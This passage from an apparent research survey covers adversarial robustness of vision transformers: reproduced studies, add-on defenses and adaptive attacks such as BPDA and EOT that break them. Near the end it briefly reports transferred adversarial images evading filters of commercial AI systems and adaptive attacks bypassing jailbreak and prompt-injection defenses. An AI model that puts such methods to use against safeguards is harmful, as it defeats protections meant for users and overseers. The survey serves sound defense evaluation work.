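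*A Reproduction Study* (Sarıtaş and Yıldız, 2025) compared the predicted and actual values in ten trained ViTs and DeiTs, using every attention head and 100 images. None of the 114,000 comparisons matched within a small tolerance. Looser measures of similarity were also low. Even with predicted and actual columns paired as favorably as possible, the highest cosine similarity among these ten models was 0.32, where 1 means identical directions. Among the nine language models also tested, the highest was 0.57.

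They also found problems with the original evidence, part of which was a loss that compares the squared length of each query in the transformed space with the squared length of the attention output. The loss falls during training, which the original paper interprets as the model learning to perform PCA. Sarıtaş and Yıldız found that the squared query length was only about 0.001, while the squared output length was orders of magnitude larger. The loss fell because the outputs became shorter, not because the two quantities converged. A projection onto perpendicular axes of unit length cannot be longer than the original vector, so an output longer than its transformed query contradicts the PCA interpretation.

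The original paper also presented evidence about eigenvectors. If the theory holds, a certain calculation should give the same number for every token. The paper reported differences close to zero, compared with eigenvalues that averaged about 40. The reproduction found eigenvalues between roughly 0.00002 and 0.0003, so small that differences near zero are weak evidence for the theory. The researchers also got similar-looking plots from vectors they had deliberately disturbed. The calculation also requires inverting a matrix that subtracts the average from a list of numbers, which is impossible because the subtraction destroys the information about the average.

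The reproduction has two limits. Sarıtaş and Yıldız standardized the keys before computing the eigenvalues because of numerical problems, and they examined ordinary transformers, not models with RPC-Attention. In a check on six models, leaving out the standardization changed some eigenvalues up to fivefold, but they stayed thousands of times smaller than those originally reported. Sarıtaş and Yıldız reject the kernel PCA explanation but accept that the layer may improve a model, and they suggest that the loop helps by working alongside attention. Testing a ViT with the same number of attention passes but with S fixed at zero would show whether separating out sparse errors contributes to the gain.

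## Redesigned blocks, filters and token selection

Many add-ons rescale attention scores or channels, filter the image before it reaches the transformer, skip some tokens, or subtract one attention map from another. These methods do not use robust statistics. Their reported gains are often larger than those in the previous section, but in several cases much of the gain comes from the training recipe or depends on which attack the researchers ran.

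### Scaling attention by position

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, changed DeiT-tiny one component at a time and measured its accuracy under FGSM. The original model's accuracy was 22.3 percent. It was 31.9 percent with a convolution added to the feed-forward network, so that neighboring tokens exchange information there, 28.4 percent when the classifier used the average of all output tokens instead of the class token, and 21.0 percent when each token could attend only within a local window. The Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) combines the changes that helped, including a convolutional stem, which applies a few convolutions to the image instead of simply cutting it into patches.

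A starred version, RVT*, adds two techniques. Position-aware attention scaling computes

softmax( QKᵀ ⊙ W_p / √D ) V,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and W_p is a learned matrix with one multiplier for each pair of positions, the same for every image. It takes the place of the usual position vectors. The purpose is to mute pairs of positions that rarely matter. With a multiplier of 0.1, an attacker who raises a raw score by 10 changes the scaled score by only 1.

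Mao and colleagues describe W_p as a soft mask, but a small multiplier moves a token's score toward zero, which does not hide the token and can raise its attention weight. For example, scores of 3, 1 and −2 give weights of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and setting the third multiplier to zero raises the third weight to 0.042. The scaling does limit how much the content of a patch can change its weight.

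The other technique, patch-wise augmentation, is used only during training. After the usual augmentation of the whole image, each patch may separately receive a slight crop, a horizontal flip or weak Gaussian noise, with a probability of 0.1 for each change.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| RVT-tiny | 78.4 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 58.2 |
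| RVT*-tiny | 79.2 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 57.0 |
| DeiT-small | 79.9 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| RVT-small | 81.7 | 51.3 | 26.2 | 50.1 |
| RVT*-small | 81.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 49.4 |

The small models best isolate the effect of the architecture, because RVT-small and DeiT-small both have 22.1 million parameters and need almost the same computation. Under PGD, RVT-small is 9.5 points more accurate than DeiT-small. Its retention ratio is also higher, at 32 percent compared with 21 percent, so higher clean accuracy does not explain the gain.

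In the tiny model, the two added techniques add another 7.9 points of accuracy under FGSM, nearly all from the augmentation. Position scaling beat ordinary position vectors in the same layers by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, while each of the three patch augmentations alone raised accuracy to 41.3–42.0 percent. In the small model, both techniques together add only 0.5 points under FGSM and 2.0 under PGD. Mao and colleagues also applied both techniques to DeiT-tiny, which then reached 29.9 percent accuracy under FGSM, 12.8 points less than RVT*-tiny. The architecture therefore helps with or without the augmentation.

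These results all come from FGSM and five-step PGD with a budget of 1, presumably out of 255. *Elliptical Attention* states the same budget, but its DeiT, which has the same clean accuracy as DeiT-tiny here, kept 26.08 percent accuracy under the full AutoAttack. DeiT-tiny kept less here under five-step PGD, which should not do more damage than AutoAttack, so the two papers probably scaled their budgets differently, and their figures are not comparable. RVT still needs testing with AutoAttack at 4/255, where an undefended ViT keeps almost no accuracy.

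### Weighting channels by where they respond

The entries of a token are called channels, and an ordinary feed-forward network combines them for each token separately. Fully Attentional Networks (FANs), from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, also give each channel a weight that depends on the whole image. The block takes the token features Z that self-attention produces. It averages the channels of each token, which gives one number per token and thus a rough map Z̄ of where the image causes activity. It then compares every channel with this map:

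output = sigmoid( W σ(Z) σ(Z̄)ᵀ / √n ) ⊙ MLP(Z).

Here σ is a softmax over the n tokens, W is a learned matrix, and MLP is the feed-forward network. The sigmoid turns each channel's score into a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies that channel in every token. Channels that respond to scattered noise should get low weights, and those that respond to a coherent object should get high ones. An earlier version of the block used a softmax over channels, in which raising one channel's weight lowers the others, leaving most channels with little weight.

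The target is ordinary corruption, and the published ablations show how much the training recipe contributes.

| Model | Clean | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 77.9 | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| With the DeiT recipe | 79.3 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Also with more, narrower layers | 79.9 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| Also with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 81.2 | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| With FAN's channel attention instead | 82.5 | 64.6 | 47.7 |

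The recipe and the change of shape lower the mCE by 7.3 points, and channel attention lowers it by another 8.5. Zhou and colleagues credit the recipe's effect mainly to CutMix and RandAugment. Mao and colleagues warn that RandAugment overlaps with the ImageNet-C corruptions, so some of the recipe's gain may come from training on transformations similar to those in the test.

Squeeze-and-Excitation, an older and simpler way of weighting channels, serves roughly as a control here, and it delivers 6.2 of the 8.5 points. Comparing channels with a spatial map therefore accounts for about 2.3. The FAN also has 28 million parameters to the plain ViT's 22 million, and the paper's ablations include no plain ViT of the larger size. The benefit varies with the host network. Adding the block lowered the mCE of Swin-T from 59.6 to 54.5 and that of ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, from 54.8 to 53.1. However, another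 table in the same paper gives 53.2 for the unmodified ConvNeXt-T, which would leave a gain of 0.1.

FANs also did well on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and corrupted street scenes, but the original paper ran no adversarial attack. Medewar and Kavitkar (2023), in *Is Attentional Channel Processing Design Required?*, attacked six FANs and DeiT-S on 1,000 images and concluded that FANs are less vulnerable. For models of similar size, the result depends on the attack. Ten steps of PGD succeeded on 94.3 percent of the small FAN's correctly labeled images and 96.8 percent of DeiT-S's. Ten steps of BIM, which is PGD without a random start, succeeded on 81.4 percent of the small FAN's and 76.8 percent of DeiT-S's. The base-sized FAN did better than DeiT-S under both attacks, but it has more than twice as many parameters. The attack budget is unclear, since the reported maximum change to a pixel is larger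 than the reported length of the whole perturbation.

Depending on relations between channels may be a weakness. *Channel Vision Transformers* (2023), a study of images with up to eight input channels, reports that a FAN beat a ViT by 65.13 to 52.06 percent, but conjectures that FANs are more sensitive when channels change at test time. The most useful next experiment would be to run AutoAttack on a FAN and a plain ViT with equal parameter counts.

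### A median filter against adversarial patches

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) presents a defense against several adversarial patches at once. The defense is built on the vector median filter, which treats each pixel as a vector of red, green and blue values. The filter replaces the central pixel of a small window with the pixel in that window that has the smallest total distance to all the others.

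Suppose a window contains five pixels. Three are nearly gray, (100, 100, 100), (103, 100, 100) and (100, 104, 100), and two belong to a red patch, (255, 0, 0). A second window is the same except that a third red pixel replaces (100, 104, 100).

| Candidate | Total distance, two red pixels | Total distance, three red pixels |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 100, 100) | 426.6 | 632.5 |
| (103, 100, 100) | **423.2** | 625.8 |
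| (100, 104, 100) | 432.5 | – |
| (255, 0, 0) | 629.2 | **417.4** |

When two pixels in the window are red, the filter outputs (103, 100, 100) and the patch disappears, whereas a plain average would give a reddish (163, 61, 60). When three are red, the filter outputs red and erases the gray pixels instead, because a median removes outliers only while they are a minority of the window.

A patch covering 1 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide, and Filtered-ViT's windows are 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. Even the widest window lies entirely inside the patch for more than half of the patch's pixels, so an ordinary median would leave most of the patch in place. It would still smooth the fine pattern inside, which might be enough to weaken the attack.

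Filtered-ViT uses a weighted median, whose output need not equal any of the pixels. Neighbor j of pixel i gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / σ_c²) · exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² / σ_p²) · (1 + λaⱼ),

where x is a pixel's color, p its position and a an attention score. The color term favors neighbors that resemble the central pixel, which can protect an outlier. Take one red pixel with eight gray neighbors at a distance of about 210, and ignore the other two terms. If σ_c is 100, each neighbor has a weight of 0.012, or about 0.1 in total, while the red pixel has a weight of 1. It holds most of the weight, so it stays. If σ_c is 200, the neighbors' weights add up to 2.7 and the red pixel disappears. The attention term could also backfire, because adversarial patches tend to attract attention.

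The filter combines the results from the three window sizes and passes the image to Smoothed-ViT, an earlier defense. Smoothed-ViT classifies many copies of the image, each with only a narrow band or block visible, and takes a vote. Smoothed-ViT without the filter is the baseline. The tests used LaVAN, a gradient method, to make small visible patches and placed them in the corners of ImageNet photographs.

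| Patches | Filtered-ViT, robust | Smoothed-ViT, robust | Filtered-ViT, "clean" | Smoothed-ViT, "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2 | 43.8 | 85.1 | 77.8 |
| Four of 1% | 46.3 | 31.2 | 79.8 | 63.3 |
| One of 4% | 36.7 | 35.3 | 67.5 | 64.7 |

The advantage is 15 points against four small patches but only 1.4 against a single patch of the same total area, as one would expect from a filter with small windows. Khanal and colleagues define clean accuracy on unaltered images, so it should not depend on the number or size of the patches, yet it falls from 85.1 to 67.5 percent. Clean accuracy is also up to 16.5 points higher with the filter, although a filter that discards detail should not raise it. This suggests that the two models differ in more than the filter.

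In the paper's ablation, using only one window size lowered robust accuracy by 6.1 points, and removing the color term lowered it by 4.8, so the color term seems to help in practice, despite the example above. The paper's explanation is less reliable, since it credits a von Mises–Fisher distribution that does not appear in the filter's equations.

Khanal and colleagues optimized a patch against a classifier but do not say whether that classifier included the filter. LaVAN patches in fixed corners, covering up to 4 percent of the image, are therefore the hardest test so far. In a harder test, the attacker would optimize the patches through both the filter and the vote, and choose where to put them.

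*STRAP-ViT* (2026) works on tokens instead of pixels and needs no training. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to find unusual tokens and applies random transformations to them. Against four published patch attacks on ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, it reports accuracy within 2 to 3 percent of clean accuracy. The defender sets the minimum number of transformed tokens to cover at least half of the patch, which requires some knowledge of the patch's size. A stronger attack would average over the random transformations and make the patch look statistically ordinary.

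### Choosing tokens by fixation

The Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT) imitates how the eye sees fine detail only where it is looking. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) builds it by adding two modules to each layer of a DeiT. The foveation module applies two small convolutions in succession to produce three versions of the tokens, with progressively wider views of the image. Each version supplies a third of the channels in the queries, keys and values.

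The fixation module computes two scores from each token's query and selects the token if the first score is higher. Selected tokens go through attention and the feed-forward network, while the others skip the layer unchanged. A term in the training loss pushes the share of selected tokens toward a chosen level. Ignoring irrelevant patches should make the model less sensitive to changes in them.

The comparison with DeiT-S is unusually well matched. The two models have 21.85 and 21.70 million parameters and the same training settings, and every figure is an average over three training runs. The dataset has 100 ImageNet classes, and the attacks in the table use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

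| Accuracy (%) | DeiT-S | FDT, all tokens | FDT, 50% target | FDT, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.9 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 75.4 |
| Corrupted | 56.0 | 62.9 | 57.8 | 48.2 |
| FFGSM, one step from a random start | 21.9 | 34.7 | 24.9 | 32.0 |
| BIM, 10 steps | 6.5 | 11.8 | 17.9 | 41.5 |
| APGD, cross-entropy, 10 steps | 8.9 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 46.7 |
| Momentum attack, 10 steps | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 16.6 |

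The version that selects all tokens shows the effect of the foveation module alone. It raises accuracy on corrupted images by 6.9 points and the retention ratio from 69 to 74 percent. Selecting fewer tokens removes most of this gain, so the added robustness to corruption comes from the convolutions rather than the fixations.

The pattern reverses under attack. The paper's headline result is a 27 percent relative gain in average accuracy over 13 tests, from 26.3 to 33.3 percent, but one of those tests is Gaussian noise. Over the 12 attacks, the average rises from 22.3 to 29.7 percent. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, which uses momentum, the 50 percent version has 3.1 percent accuracy, compared with 0.9 percent for DeiT-S.

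The version with a 20 percent target keeps 16.6 percent accuracy under the momentum attack, which is surprisingly high for a model without adversarial training. But some of the other attacks may have failed, because ten steps of BIM and APGD leave it with 41.5 and 46.7 percent, while a single step of FFGSM at the same budget leaves only 32.0 percent.

The selection step is a likely cause. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which of two scores is higher, so the selection has a derivative of zero nearly everywhere. According to the paper's appendix, the attacks used the deployed model's hard selection, not the smooth substitute that makes training possible. Each attack step therefore reflected the tokens the model had selected, but the gradient contained no information about how to change the selection. An attacker who could make the model skip the object or process a misleading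 patch might do much better.

So far, FDT has a small advantage over a matched baseline under the momentum attack. It is not yet known whether token selection itself protects the model. Finding out would require an attack that has a usable gradient through the fixation module and runs for more than ten steps.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

Differential attention, which Ye, Dong and colleagues introduced for language models, computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys and outputs

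(A₁ − λA₂) V.

The value of λ usually starts at 0.8, and training can change it. The aim is to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens, much as noise-canceling headphones subtract background sound.

This can work because the subtraction cancels part of any disturbance that affects both maps equally. If the maps give one token the weights a₁ and a₂, and a disturbance adds n to both, then a₁ − λa₂ changes by (1 − λ)n, which is a fifth of n when λ is 0.8.

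An attacker looks for changes that the maps do not share. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of a₁ and a₂ with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ changes the difference by about (g₁ − λg₂)·δ, and the best δ of length ε achieves ε‖g₁ − λg₂‖. Expanding the square gives

‖g₁ − λg₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + λ²‖g₂‖² − 2λ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. If they are equally long and λ is 0.8, the largest response, relative to that of a₁ alone, is as follows.

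| cos θ | Relative response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.28 |
| −1 | 1.80 |

When the gradients point the same way, subtraction suppresses adversarial perturbations as well as shared noise. When they point in opposite directions, the same pixel change raises one weight and lowers the other, and subtraction adds the two effects. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favors opposed gradients, because the layer works best when the first map emphasizes the useful tokens and the second neglects them. They often measured opposed gradients, especially in models with a single attention layer. By their own formula, however, the response can grow even when the gradients are not opposed. In this example, it grows whenever cos θ is below 0.4.

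The derivation compares the difference with one of its own maps, but the comparison that matters in practice is with an ordinary ViT, whose gradients may be larger or smaller. The paper tries to bound the ratio between the two by dividing one upper bound by another, which does not bound the ratio, so the argument depends on the experiments.

In one-layer models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded more often against differential attention than against ordinary attention. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 1/255, the success rate rose from 40.7 percent when λ started at 0.5 to 85.0 percent at 0.8, then fell to 41.6 percent at 0.95. If the gradients were opposed and fixed in size, a larger λ should always make the model more vulnerable, so training must also change the gradients.

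Adding layers lowered the attack success rate at 1/255 until differential attention was more robust than ordinary attention, under both PGD and AutoAttack. At 4/255, nearly every attack succeeded against both. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that each layer cancels part of the disturbance left by the previous one, but they assume this reduction in their analysis rather than derive it. In four-layer models on Tiny ImageNet, differential attention was still less robust at 1/255, where PGD succeeded on 28.2 percent of images, compared with 23.1 percent for ordinary attention. At 4/255, the figures were 63.2 and 64.9 percent.

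The best result for differential attention so far is higher accuracy than a matched ViT under AutoAttack at 1/255, and it holds only for deep models on small images. Training full-size ViTs on ImageNet with and without the subtraction, several times each, would show whether it holds more generally.

### Spreading attention more evenly

*QUEST* (2026) proposes attention that is computed on a sphere and modulated by the query, so that it focuses more evenly on the relevant parts of an object. It reports higher accuracy than standard attention under FGSM, PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack, and a further gain when combined with Elliptical Attention. But it uses the attack setup from the Elliptical Attention paper, whose problems the previous section described. It also measured a clean accuracy of 71.53 percent for Elliptical Attention, compared with 72.36 percent in the original paper. Its gains would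 be easier to trust if AutoAttack were rerun with a verified budget.

PatchGuard has better evidence, although for a different task. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, train a ViT to find anomalies such as defects in manufactured parts or tumors in brain scans. The model receives an image and gives each patch an anomaly score. During training, a penalty equal to

1 / (sum of all attention weights that are at most 1/n),

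with n the number of patches, pushes small weights up toward 1/n and so evens out the attention. The model also trains on adversarial perturbations with a budget of 8/255.

The ablation removes only the penalty and keeps the adversarial training. The table shows detection scores as AUROC, the probability (in percent) that an anomalous image gets a higher score than a normal one. PGD ran for 1,000 steps at 8/255. The last column gives the lowest score under any of six strong attacks, including AutoAttack.

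| Dataset | Without penalty, PGD | With penalty, PGD | With penalty, lowest of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 60.7 | 71.1 | 69.2 |
| VisA | 62.9 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| BTAD | 74.3 | 82.1 | 80.7 |
| BraTS2021 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 80.3 |

Nafez and colleagues do not report the other five attacks for the model without the penalty, but those attacks could only lower its scores further. The penalty's advantage therefore holds under every attack they tried, though the penalty lowers scores on clean images by 0.9 to 3.3 points. Multiplying the penalty's weight by five lowers the score on MVTec AD to 64.1 under PGD and from 88.1 to 80.1 on clean images.

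Their theoretical argument is weaker. They derive an upper limit on the perturbation an attacker needs and show that this limit can be larger when attention is spread out, but a higher limit does not prevent a small perturbation from succeeding. The penalty still needs testing on ordinary image classification and against an attack that targets the attention scores.

Starting from adversarial training also makes the comparison stricter, because the baseline is already robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) takes the same approach with a small module that rescales a network's internal activations and reports gains on top of several adversarial training methods.

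## Attacking the add-on itself

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. This is often enough for a network built from ordinary layers, but it can miss weaknesses in an add-on that masks gradients. Testing such an add-on requires an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how the defense works. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack has to come after the defense is final. If the designers change the defense in response, they need a new attack, just as someone who tunes a model on test results needs new test data.

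### Building an adaptive attack

The first task is to find where the gradient stops being useful. A researcher can move an image along its gradient and compare the actual rise in the loss with the rise the gradient predicts. The move should be about as large as one step of the attack, because a hard selection of tokens appears constant under a much smaller one. Repeating the comparison while replacing one part of the module at a time shows which part causes a mismatch.

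Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Mahmood and colleagues used as a check on undefended ViTs, deals with operations that have no useful derivative. The attack runs the real model forward, but when it computes gradients it replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth stand-in. Suppose a defense first applies a transformation g, such as JPEG compression, and then a classifier h. If g(x) stays close to x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which gives

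∇ₓ h(g(x)) ≈ ∇h, evaluated at g(x).

For example, suppose a model rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10, and its loss rises by 2 for every unit the rounded value rises. A pixel value of 102 rounds to 100. The true derivative there is zero, so PGD doesn't move. If the identity replaces rounding when the gradient is computed, the gradient is 2 and PGD increases the pixel value. A first step to 104 leaves the rounded value at 100, but a second step to 106 raises it to 110, which raises the loss by 20.

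The attack should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another. BPDA gradients are also slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

For random defenses they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over k random draws t₁, …, t_k at every step:

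(1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( f(tᵢ(x)), y ).

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so averaging helps by making that sign more likely to be right. If the noise in an entry is normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times the entry's true value, a single draw has the right sign 54 percent of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 62 percent, and averaging 100 raises it to 84 percent.

If the model contains a long loop, an attacker can use BPDA to replace the whole loop with a stand-in. The attacker can also search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, so the gradient never has to pass through the loop.

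The attack also needs a loss suited to the module. Maximizing cross-entropy targets only the final label, but that label may depend on an earlier decision by the module. Adding a loss term for that decision lets the attack target it directly. Attention-Fool did this by raising the attention scores before the softmax.

The table gives a starting point for some of the modules in the previous two sections.

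| Module | What a standard gradient misses | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Foveated Dynamic Transformer | How to change which tokens the model selects | A sigmoid of the two scores' difference on the backward pass |
| Elliptical Attention | The image's effect on the weights M | Computing M with gradients switched on |
| STRAP-ViT | Which tokens count as unusual, and the other random transformations | A smooth cutoff on the backward pass, with EOT |

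Finally, transferred and query-only attacks check the result, because they don't need gradients from the defended model. A matched baseline is an ideal source for a transferred attack, because a perturbation that fools it will probably fool the defended model too, unless the module helps. Much less similar source models can also work. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD on public CLIP models and transferred the images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests of identity manipulation and filter evasion, the attacks succeeded 22 to 100 percent of the time across six systems.

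### The record of broken defenses

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques in 2018 to break six of nine defenses fully and one partly. The table shows some of the results. Its rows aren't directly comparable because the defenses used different datasets and budgets.

| Defense | Technique | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
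| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The BPDA stand-in replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. In the designers' own tests, perturbations transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67 percent while their white-box attack left it at 80 percent, which was already a sign of a problem.

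The second row matters most for anyone adding a module to a robust model. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 47 percent accuracy at the same budget, so the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, so it never learned to resist a stronger one. Of the nine defenses, the two whose claimed robustness they could not reduce were both forms of adversarial training.

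The designers of random resizing considered an attack that averages over many more random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten random draws. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image toward a more probable one. Its designers thought this process was too deep to differentiate, but BPDA avoided differentiating it.

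After 2018, more designers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defenses whose designers had attempted such tests, and broke all thirteen. They chose the defenses to illustrate a range of strategies, so the result does not estimate how often defenses fail in general. It does show that an attack described as adaptive may still be weak. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated."

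The same techniques still work against simple defenses. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two transformations meant to protect AI agents that process web-shop pages. Against attackers who did not know the defense, accuracy was 40.0 percent with JPEG compression and 39.6 percent with added Gaussian noise. Attacks using BPDA through the compression and EOT over the noise lowered accuracy to 8.3 and 12.1 percent, respectively. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drops are far larger than the sampling error. The EOT attack averaged over only two noise draws at each step, and using more might lower the second figure further. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

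### Designs that a standard benchmark cannot test

An adaptive attack takes expert work for each model, and the results are hard to compare. RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack on all its entries. Croce and colleagues set three restrictions to keep that test meaningful. A model's gradients with respect to its input should generally be nonzero, its forward pass should be deterministic, and it should not run an optimization loop during prediction. A model that breaks one of these rules could still be robust, but AutoAttack alone would be poor evidence of it.

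Several add-ons fall outside the rules. Median-of-means attention and STRAP-ViT are randomized. The Foveated Dynamic Transformer has a nonzero overall gradient because gradients pass through the selected tokens, but none pass through the selection itself. SPKDE solves an optimization problem in every layer, and RPC-Attention runs a few iterations of a solver.

An attacker can compute gradients through all six iterations of RPC-Attention, which add about as much depth as six attention passes, so a loop this short is not necessarily an obstacle. But the gradients also need to be informative. In its first iteration, the loop clips each key entry at the threshold by subtracting any excess. A clipped entry has a slope of zero, so the gradient gives the attacker no information about how to bring it back below the threshold. BPDA with the identity function would restore that information. The starting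 threshold is very high, so clipping probably affects few entries, which is easy to check by counting them.

A loop inside an add-on can hide a loss of robustness. One entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard adds a neural ODE block, which solves a differential equation inside the network, to an adversarially trained model. Under AutoAttack, the combination has 71.28 percent robust accuracy and the original model has 66.58 percent, an apparent gain of nearly 5 points. When evaluators also tested the combination on perturbations made against the original model, its accuracy fell to 64.20 percent, about 2 points below the original.

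Hard selection causes similar problems. The model by Xiao and colleagues in the earlier AutoAttack table keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 18.5 percent, and RobustBench now lists 7.40 percent, after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more run of APGD. A token selector also keeps the highest-scoring items and drops the rest, so any robustness claimed for it is equally doubtful until someone attacks it properly.

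### MeanSparse: a gain that disappears under BPDA

A module can satisfy all three restrictions and still mislead AutoAttack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, proposed an operator that goes in front of the activation functions of a model that has already had adversarial training. For each channel it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set, and computes

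output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and output = a otherwise,

where a is the incoming value. The idea is that small variations around the mean tell the model little about the image but give an attacker something to exploit.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α is 0.25. The operator then replaces every value between 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.5, so the derivative inside that band is zero. If an attacker pushed an input from 0.55 to 0.61, the output would change from 0.50 to 0.61, but the gradient at 0.55 does not reflect this change. For normally distributed values, about a fifth of all entries would fall inside the band. Gradients pass through the other entries as usual, so the model as a whole has nonzero gradients. It is also deterministic and has no loop.

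Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients, but point out that it also helps against black-box attacks. They report that their own adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy only slightly, leaving it well above the original model's. Later evaluations listed on RobustBench, which combine both versions of APGD with BPDA, contradict that result. The CIFAR-10 figures come from the leaderboard already mentioned, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from a separate RobustBench page.

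| Trained model | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappears. The differences of 0.6 points in the first row and 0.4 in the last are small enough to be sampling error on 10,000 test images, so they don't show that the operator does harm. The 2.1-point loss in the second row is less likely to be sampling error. One possible cause is the jump at the edge of the band. In the example above, moving an input from 0.599 to 0.601 moves the output from 0.5 to 0.601, about 50 times as far, so the operator can enlarge a small change as well as remove it.

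The way Amini and colleagues chose α may have added to the problem. They searched for the value that gave the highest robust accuracy while maintaining clean accuracy. If the attack used in such a search can't get past the operator, the search favors settings that block the attack over settings that make the model more robust.

The operator also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a Swin-L transformer on ImageNet from 59.56 to 62.12 percent. This result is the most relevant to vision transformers, but it was measured with AutoAttack without BPDA, so it needs the same test. The two CIFAR-10 gains were between 1 and 1.6 points, about the size of those reported for Elliptical Attention and RPC-Attention, so masking on this scale could also account for all of the gains from those two methods.

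### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

An adaptive attack can also be wrong. In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense for which they claimed about 72 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The model receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Separate classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores.

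CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that its top class has a score of zero. It then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is also zero, and returns each class's third-highest score. If five layers give one class the shifted scores 0, −1, −2, −4 and −6, the result is −2. Raising the fourth score from −4 to −3 doesn't change the result, so the attack gets no signal that it has made progress. A plain average would rise from −2.6 to −2.4.

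In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr posted an adaptive attack that reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort could not reproduce the result and found the reason in their code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its perturbation relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents that the largest pixel change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and that it could reach 160/255, a budget at which no model can be robust. Zhang confirmed the error on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later.

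Fort's note of January 22, 2025, concerns that first version. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) fixed the bug and added results from a second team in the corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defense with its official code, and the table shows its accuracy on 100 images at the proper budget of 8/255. Each of the last three rows adds to the attack in the row above.

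| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Made on a copy with averaging in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More random draws, hinge loss and other adjustments | 11.3 | 13.8 |

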